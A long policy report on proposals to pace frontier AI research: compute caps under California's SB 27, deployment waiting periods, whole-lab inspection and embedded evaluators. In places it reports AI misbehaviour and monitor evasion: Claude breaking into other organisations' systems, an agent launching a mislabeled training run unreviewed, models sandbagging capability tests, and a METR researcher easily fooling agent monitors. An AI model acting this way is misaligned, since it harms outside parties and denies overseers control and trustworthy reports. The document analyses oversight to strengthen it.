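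Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their compute shares, their models' capabilities and the results of employee surveys, including how much AI speeds up employees' work. Before imposing a limit, the Office of Emergency Services would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

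The bill combines a cap with a waiting period because they work at different times. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict internal use than reallocate compute.

The bill does not yet specify the maximum share or the length of the waiting period. A court could order a company to comply, and fines could reach $1 million or a yet-to-be-specified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, less than 2% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year on research. The bill's power to deter the largest companies therefore depends on the percentage. Only the attorney general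 could enforce the law, and there are no criminal penalties.

### Gaps that supporters see

Lifland and colleagues object most strongly to the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its AI research with these smaller models. They think algorithms are probably already improving so fast that a new model below the threshold could beat larger models that had completed a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

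This would take very rapid progress. If the older model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the waiting period is six months, algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient in those six months. At the threefold annual improvement that the MIRI researchers cited in 2025, that would take about two years. It would probably take less, because METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up since then, and small models can learn from the output of larger ones. How soon the exemption would defeat the waiting period is uncertain. It could weaken the cap sooner if experiments on small models do not count, because researchers commonly test ideas on small models first.

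The exemption also affects who has to comply. The $1 billion threshold counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company might escape the cap by moving its spending to smaller models. Frontier companies could also let startups do the research. A startup could use the frontier companies' newest models without a waiting period, and its work would not count toward their caps. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would then reach the frontier companies.

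Verification would begin 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit, so it would largely have to take the companies' word that they were complying. Larsen and Dean consider even basic auditing too weak for a slowdown. The bill also measures computing in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. A developer with many types of chips could make its research share look small through its choice of method and of which chips to assign to research or customers.

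Lifland and colleagues fear all this may come too late. One team member's median forecast for an AI that surpasses human researchers is May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and the others' forecasts are later in 2027. They say the bill could, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. If their forecasts are right, independent verification would begin roughly a year or more after the event the cap is meant to delay.

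### Doubts and opposition

The first reactions came mostly from people who favor a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but expects "some very good objections to its key provisions". A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps set as a fraction of compute.

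Such caps reward companies for gaining customers. Under a 15% cap, a company that adds 85 chips for customers can add 15 for research, so the largest sellers of AI also keep the largest research programs. A company with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. An absolute cap would avoid this problem, but it would have to be revised often as chips and algorithms improved.

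Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that it is much easier to support pacing than to defend any of the "many flawed mechanisms" for it. Leicht still wants people to work out the mechanisms now, because policymakers may otherwise adopt a bad one in a crisis.

Critics of a purely American slowdown also fear that China would take the lead. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that compute will speed up research more as AI does more of the work. But a research cap that applied only to American companies would remove much of that advantage. If they cut their research share from 66% to 15% and Chinese companies stayed at 66%, a ninefold lead in research compute would shrink to about twofold. Parrack also considers the objection that China might overtake every individual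 American company if it pooled its chips. Lifland and colleagues argue, however, that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would be learning from less capable American models and would have less to steal.

Congress could also block the bill. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek. Nobody has formally introduced it. If it became law as written before the end of 2027, it could block California's cap until 2030, long after the dates by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human researchers.

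## A waiting period before a new model may do AI research

A waiting period, also called a deployment lag, would limit which models may do AI research. A company could test and sell a new frontier model as soon as it was trained, but could not use it for capabilities research until a set time had passed. SB 27 would combine such a wait with its cap on how much computing AI research gets.

A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement without banning AI from research altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that companies have used models to do for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks that models may soon be able to do this and that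 no company should let them. He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose model A helps build model B, which then helps build model C. Without a waiting period, B starts work on C as soon as its training ends. A 60-day wait leaves the research to A during that time, so research continues, but more slowly than it would with B.

The time lost depends on how much better B is. If W is the wait, and v_A and v_B are the speeds of research with each model, C arrives later by

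W × (1 − v_A / v_B).

If B makes research 50% faster than A does, a 60-day wait delays C by 20 days. If B makes it only 10% faster, the delay is about five days.

This formula holds only while each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If models became so good at research that they could build a successor in two weeks, the wait would matter much more. No model trained in the last 60 days could help with research, so models could go through at most six rounds of building their successors a year, however capable they were. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect a wait to have the most effect when progress is fastest and most dangerous. They add that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

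A waiting period also gives the developer time to find out whether a new model would sabotage research or try to pass its own goals on to the next model. The developer can sell the model during the wait, so the public may get to use it before the developer's own AI researchers, who now usually get new models first.

### From nine months to two weeks

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. This lag would slow the feedback loop in which AI models help build better ones. A variant, which elifland and romeo call a freeze, would stop the loop at a fixed level of capability by forbidding AI research with any model above it.

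annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a wait of 10 days that might rise to 90. It would rule out all internal use except safety testing. The wait might have to grow because more capable models can have problems that short tests miss, for example in very long tasks or when many agents work together.

In his November 30 essay, Amodei recommends a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. This is one of his five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and pacing the frontier more generally. He also announced there that Anthropic would adopt an experimental 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan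 to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

| Version | Length of the wait | Status | Most turns of the loop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | About nine months | Proposal | 1 |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | Proposed legal minimum | 4 to 6 |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Proposal | 36, falling to 4 |
| Anthropic | 14 days | Voluntary experiment | 26 |

The last column accounts only for the wait. The real numbers would be lower, because companies also need time to do the research and train the next model.

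A nine-month wait would slow the loop most, but it would be longer than the lead American models have over Chinese ones, which Lifland and colleagues estimate at about four to eight months. If only the United States adopted it, Chinese companies could do research with models one to five months more advanced than the ones American companies could use. The Americans' larger supply of chips would make up for some of this. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than that lead.

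### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). This delay affects one training run, whereas the 14-day wait starts after training and applies to each new frontier model.

The six-week delay to the start of Anthropic's run probably slows progress less than the two-week delay. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay, so the run will start later but with better methods.

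### Why 60 days might buy 126

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each new model has to wait, but they are still modest because the best model that has finished its wait is only slightly behind the newest one.

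Lifland used the same model and got similar results:

| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only major new models would delay progress less. Both analyses rely on the same model, so their agreement does not show that the model is right.

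The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that compute will grow by about 180% a year and that AI will quickly get better at judging which research is worth doing. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a modified version in which AI improves much more slowly at one part of this judgment, telling whether a measured gain has real value. This change moved the date at which AI outperforms top human experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is nearly five times the delay from a 60-day wait. If AI improves this slowly, each new model adds less to research, so a wait would probably cause a shorter delay.

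The effect of a waiting period also depends on how much of the recent speedup came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopted METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, and moved their forecasts earlier. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, withholding the newest model slows a company less, which would favor a compute cap over a waiting period.

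### Six generations times 14 days

The mathematician Olle Häggström did a much simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

Häggström intends this as a generous estimate, since it assumes that research stops completely during each wait and that no unused improvements pile up. He also suspects that six generations may be too many. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half as long, mainly because they assume research continues with the older model during the wait. Spread over six generations, that would be about six days lost per 14-day wait.

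Neither calculation comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. However, the 60 to 90 days are only a starting point, and the waiting period has a narrower purpose than pacing as a whole. They quote Amodei describing it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating dangerously. A 60-day wait could do something similar for AI research even if it delayed superintelligence by only four months.

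### Is a short wait worth having?

The best argument for Anthropic's 14-day wait is that it gives the company practice with a kind of rule nobody has tried before. Anthropic will have to decide which models the rule covers, which work counts as capabilities research, and how to keep the new model out of that work. It is better to make mistakes in these decisions now than when a longer wait is urgent. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in the practice.

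One company could also adopt a short wait alone without losing much. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the wait to cost much. Competitors could copy a 14-day wait more easily than a nine-month one, and Amodei hopes that good practices will spread because competitors want to attract the same staff and customers.

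But because the wait is such a small burden, it may also achieve little. Häggström objects that Amodei considers a wait of 60 to 90 days desirable but will not adopt it unless competitors do too. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy of leading by example. He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set the standard, and that this standard is "still woefully inadequate".

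Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe. On that view, even the nine-month version would only gain time for an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The benefit of the 14-day wait depends largely on whether other companies adopt it. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, OpenAI may reach the dangerous capabilities first, and the world gains much less than 37 days. The experiment is worth doing for what it teaches, but it does not yet slow AI development much.

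### When the clock starts

As developers keep changing a model's weights, they save many versions, called checkpoints. The rule has to specify which checkpoint starts the waiting period.

Under SB 27, the wait would run from the last change to the weights. This rule is clear, but it could discourage repairs. If a company found a flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait and fixed it with a little more training, it would have to start the wait again. If the wait ran from the first checkpoint instead, a company could save an early version, train it for another 60 days and then use a much better model immediately.

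annawang's solution is to give each checkpoint its own clock. The company computes a hash of the exact weights and files it with an auditor, and the wait for those weights starts then. The company can keep training while it waits. If it files a checkpoint every week under a 14-day rule, its newest usable version will always be two to three weeks old. A late repair then delays only the repaired version. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

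annawang considered blocking further training during the wait as well, but rejected the idea. Developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate until training resumed.

The hash shows only that the weights existed when the company filed it. The auditor would need records of the company's internal inference to check whether the company had kept the weights out of its research until then, and which weights its agents are running now. The auditor could then rerun a sample of requests to see which model had answered them.

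### What counts as a new model

Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could avoid the wait by making many small updates. Ten updates that each made a model 3% better would make it 34% better overall. annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains are counted together. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would pay a penalty.

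This comparison requires a good test of capability, and a company could train its model to do badly on it. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training a copy of the model on research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI auditors look for signs that the company trained the model to do badly. A threshold in FLOP would remove the need for a test, but SB 27's threshold would exempt small models that may soon be good enough for AI research.

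Companies could also make an old model a better researcher without changing its weights, by using better software for coordinating agents or more computing power for each answer. Because these rules apply to newly trained weights, such improvements would not start a new waiting period.

### The company's research and its customers'

annawang's version is the easiest to check inside a company. If staff may use a waiting model only for safety testing, any other internal request breaks the rule, and the auditor need not ask what it was for. The drawback is that the company's lawyers and accountants could not use a model that its customers already had.

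Amodei's proposal and SB 27 restrict only certain kinds of research, so auditors would have to judge the purpose of the work. For example, an engineer might use the new model to make a chatbot cheaper to run. That would benefit customers, but it would also let the company run more research agents on the same chips. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to make such judgments, and would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring. They would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

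An auditor could use the logs that Larsen and Dean propose for compute disclosures to search for research jobs started by a model still in its waiting period. But as Lifland points out, a company could break the rule by running the model on chips that the auditor does not monitor. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this would be easier to hide than a training run.

Customers are harder to deal with, because they can use the new model for AI research from the first day. Their work could reach the developer in several ways:

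- The developer could pay another company to generate training data with the new model and then buy the data.
- It could train on its customers' conversations.
- It could copy a better training method that a startup had found with the model's help.

Lifland and colleagues propose reserving a minimum share of computing for customers. To protect that share, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. The same promises would deal with the first two routes here. If the penalties for breaking these promises were harsh, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to enforce them.

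Copied methods are much harder to police. Lifland and colleagues write that SB 27 would forbid a developer to use a waiting model's output to materially improve its frontier architectures or training. But if a startup publishes a good idea, the developer's researchers will read it, and perhaps nobody will know which model helped find it. A wait that also covered customers' AI research would reduce the problem, but the developer would then have to recognize that research among millions of requests. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that the developer's classifiers would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

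### What happened when governments held models back

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a finished frontier model off the market within days of its release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and that the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on June 12. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

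The government pointed to a known way to bypass the safeguards but published no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities. It trained a classifier to block the method, then restored access in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again 19 days after the directive, on July 1.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Perez attributes the government's influence over the company to voluntary agreements between them. An executive order from early June had explicitly withheld authority for a mandatory approval process for new models, and no American law specifies who may order a model halted. The government therefore had to improvise, using an export rule in one case and persuasion in the other.

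Neither case is a precedent for a waiting period. A halt to release is easy to check because customers notice at once when a model disappears, but outsiders can't see whether a company is using a model for research. The directive did apply inside Anthropic, but its reported terms concerned users' nationality, not what they used the models for.

The two kinds of restriction can work against each other. A company that can't sell its new model may have spare chips, and it could use both the chips and the model for AI research. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse and gives competitors less to copy, but it could speed up recursive self-improvement inside the company. A waiting period instead lets customers use the model while the company's AI researchers have to wait.

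Another difference is that Anthropic got its models back after fixing a particular weakness, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if testing has found a serious problem. Amodei would therefore also let the government, under a defined legal process, block a model's release or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing such risks is still poor.

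## Inspectors inside AI companies

Several of the limits described so far depend on why a company did a piece of work. Chips and network taps can show what the machines did, but an inspector who talks to the engineers and reads their messages has a better chance of learning the purpose.

In August 2026 AI Frontiers published a plan for whole-lab inspection, based on an idea from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. The United States and China would send inspectors into each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and compute records. They would see about as much as the company's head of security, but they could not change anything.

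### One training job, from the log to a finding

Suppose an agreement allows post-training only if it makes a model harder to misuse, and forbids AI agents to start training runs. An investigation might go like this:

1. The inspectors sort the week's jobs by the computing they used. One job, labeled "robustness training", ran on 2,000 H100s for six days, which comes to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% efficiency.
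2. They open the training data. A fifth of the tasks contain attempts to trick the model, and the rest are ordinary programming problems.
3. They ask for tests of the model from before and after the job. It resists tricks about as well as before, but it now solves 58% of a set of research engineering tasks, up from 41%.
4. The work log shows that an AI agent submitted the job at 3 a.m. In a message from the previous evening, an engineer had told the agent to raise the model's coding scores.
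5. The inspectors interview the engineer and the manager separately. The engineer says that the agent chose the label, and the manager admits that nobody reviewed the job.
6. The inspectors report two violations to both governments: the job trained a forbidden ability, and an agent started it.

A network tap would have shown only that the chips were training a model, which this agreement allows. The inspectors could not have stopped the training run, because their access is read-only. The company's government would have to order the company to delete the new weights, and the other government would have to decide whether deleting them was enough.

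### Rules about how people and agents work

AI Frontiers lists several rules that inspectors could enforce but that would be hard to enforce with instruments. To prevent AI from doing AI research autonomously, inspectors would check whether the largest jobs were capabilities research. They could also limit how long agents work alone, watch how much compute goes to internal inference, and make sure people decide when to start a training run or deploy a model.

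Inspectors could measure how much each round of post-training improved a model and forbid the company from deploying it if the gain was too large. They could also approve post-training by subject, for example allowing medicine and resistance to attacks but not general coding.

A human inspector might help enforce a limit on how long agents work alone, for example. A log can record that a person clicked "continue" every hour, but not whether they read anything. An inspector can ask the person what the agent had been doing.

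### Do the records already exist?

The plan assumes that companies already keep the records inspectors would need. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of every experiment, so they would mainly have to let inspectors read these records.

Anthropic's recent experience supports this assumption but also shows how easily a search can miss something. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts.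 A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious.

Anthropic was searching its own records and had no apparent motive to overlook anything. A foreign inspector would know the systems less well and might face a company that was hiding something. A person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 75 working years to read the 9.2 million that were flagged, so inspectors would have to let AI do most of the reading.

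A company, or one of its AI agents, might also interfere with the monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test the software that monitors its agents. Acting as an agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This is a good argument for giving inspectors many kinds of records. To fool them, a company would have to keep its messages, code, chip records and employees' accounts consistent for months, which is much harder than editing one log.

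### Work at other sites

Inspectors inside declared companies can't see a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers argues that a large secret project would be hard to hide, because governments could track chips and look for large data centers. This argument is fairly convincing, but the 1.5% of chips that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss could be enough to exceed a strict training cap.

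A secret site would also need researchers. If 40 of a company's best engineers left in the same month, inspectors could notice and ask where they had gone. Inspectors would be less likely to notice a few people testing new algorithms on a handful of chips.

Companies in countries outside the agreement would have no inspectors, and neither would startups that the agreement did not count as frontier companies. AI Frontiers suggests that if China or the United States refused inspection, the other could restrict its chip supply or sabotage its training runs. Such threats might persuade a government to let inspectors in, but they would not help find a hidden site, and sabotage could start the kind of conflict a slowdown is meant to prevent.

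### Secrets handed to a rival

The most controversial part of the plan is that American and Chinese officials would read the research of each other's companies. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because the secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in internal chat channels. Governments can also bribe or coerce insiders and break into networks.

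Secrets plausibly leak already, but inspectors with full access could still learn more than spies do. An inspector could read all the files and ask the engineers to explain them, while a spy gets only some and may not know which ones matter. Companies still act as if they have a lot to protect. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research this autumn, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

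While an agreement lasts, neither country can make full use of the other's secrets. If it collapses, both could resume the race with everything they have learned. The country with better methods would lose more, though the United States would still have far more chips. Better security also makes the plan harder to accept, because a company whose secrets no longer leak has more to lose from an inspection.

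### Counting warheads and reading research

AI Frontiers compares the plan to nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited bases in each other's countries and counted warheads by hand. The two countries did this without trusting each other, even during the collapse of the Soviet Union.

But inspectors can count warheads. If a missile carries more than its owner declared, both sides can see the discrepancy. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they were built. Research has no comparable unit to count. One idea can matter more than a thousand experiments, and it can fit into a short message. An inspector can't judge whether the idea breaks the rules without learning it.

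Nuclear inspectors also came only occasionally, with the New START treaty of 2010 allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year. Whole-lab inspectors would have to be in the companies all the time, because a forbidden experiment may take only a night. The nuclear precedent is therefore better evidence that rivals will admit inspectors than that inspectors can follow research, and it applies most directly to counting chips.

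### Too few people, and too slow

Inspectors would be greatly outnumbered. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Governments could send many more people, but they would need experts who understand frontier research and don't work for one of the companies.

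Speed is a more serious problem, because AI agents can run experiments all night. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors direct the company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to search the records for violations. The company's own agents are a poor choice if the company may be cheating, because it trained them. An outside system would be safer for the inspectors, but it would let a rival government's AI read all the company's records.

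The rules could make the inspectors' job easier. If agents had to stop regularly for a person to review their work, there would be fewer decisions that nobody at the company could explain. Whole-lab inspection would therefore work best if it started before AI did most of the research, because after that the employees being interviewed might not understand the work either.

### Embedded evaluators

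Companies have begun a voluntary form of inspection without any agreement between governments. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called giving them this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

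On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a METR team. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what the six employees publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

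In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would disqualify many of these employees. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak, because a bank can't send its supervisor away. A law could stop AI companies from sending inspectors away, and Amodei has since proposed one, but it would not by itself supply more evaluators or loosen their social ties.

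In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could have left the project without the public finding out. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These were reasonable concessions for a pilot, but an inspector enforcing a slowdown could not make them, since a company's sudden withdrawal might be the best available evidence of cheating.

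OpenAI has also said it will accept embedded evaluators, but most of the industry has promised less. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

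In December the signatories agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and publish a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are to follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor as promised without giving it anything like an employee's access.

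### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

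*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

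Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. But the internal report was their only source, and they could not check it against the company's logs or models. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new terms in October, so Anthropic could still have vetoed it, though it did not remove anything.

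METR had more access when it studied how fast Anthropic was progressing. It saw internal test results, compute and staffing data, and employee surveys, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. This was enough to find places where the public account was too confident. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

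In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from automated research had been low in July. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The measurements were much too uncertain to enforce a speed limit. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule had allowed 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic could have argued that it was complying. Inspectors could much more easily prove that a particular training job broke a rule, as in the earlier example.

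Because of the redactions, the public cannot check much of METR's assessment. An American regulator with access to the evidence might accept this arrangement, but China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit whose best evidence it could not see. Whole-lab inspection avoids this problem by letting each government examine the evidence itself, but it exposes the secrets that Anthropic redacted.

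### Does a slowdown have to wait for new technology?

Many skeptics think verifying a slowdown would require new technology, because the equipment that would let rivals monitor each other without exposing trade secrets isn't yet secure against a hostile state. AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could verify a slowdown without any new inventions. They could start now, and the time gained could be used to develop better equipment.

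Harack, Trager and colleagues take a position between the two in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They made pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware. Verifying rules on developing and running AI in data centers would take a serious effort over a few years. One version would need simple monitoring devices in the data centers, plus a shared facility that both sides had checked and that could examine sensitive data without revealing it.

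The disagreement is partly about what governments would accept. If they let foreign officials read their companies' research, they can start with people and records that already exist, but if they insist on secrecy, they need the devices and the shared facility first. The choice is easier inside the United States, because American inspectors would not be handing secrets to a rival country. Congress could require every frontier company to admit them, and the main obstacles would be finding enough qualified people and keeping competitors from getting the information they collect. AI Frontiers is probably right that inspection between the United States and China is technically possible now, but neither government has agreed to it, and the country that is ahead would have to give up more.

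## How long the limits would hold

A limit that works well in its first month may restrict very little two years later, even if everyone obeys it. Developers learn to train equally good models with less compute, chipmakers sell more chips, and some companies publish weights that nobody can take back.

### A fixed cap and better algorithms

Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate of about threefold a year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

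If the factor is r, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows a model that would have taken

C × rᵗ

FLOP when the cap began. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the two ends of that range and a value in between give:

| Yearly factor | What the cap allows after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until the cap is 100 times looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
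| 60 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

Small clusters also become more capable. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own unregistered under the MIRI draft, would take about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of progress, they could train an equally capable model in 12 weeks at the slowest rate or five hours at the fastest.

A low cap may become less effective more slowly than these estimates suggest. They come from years in which researchers could work freely, and a treaty might restrict their research. Many improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model's weights for each token. It might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of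 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A rate measured on the largest models would then overstate how fast a low cap becomes less effective.

### Seven times faster since early 2026

The rate can also change suddenly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51. The model's score is the average over all tokens.

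OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that publishing the record would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

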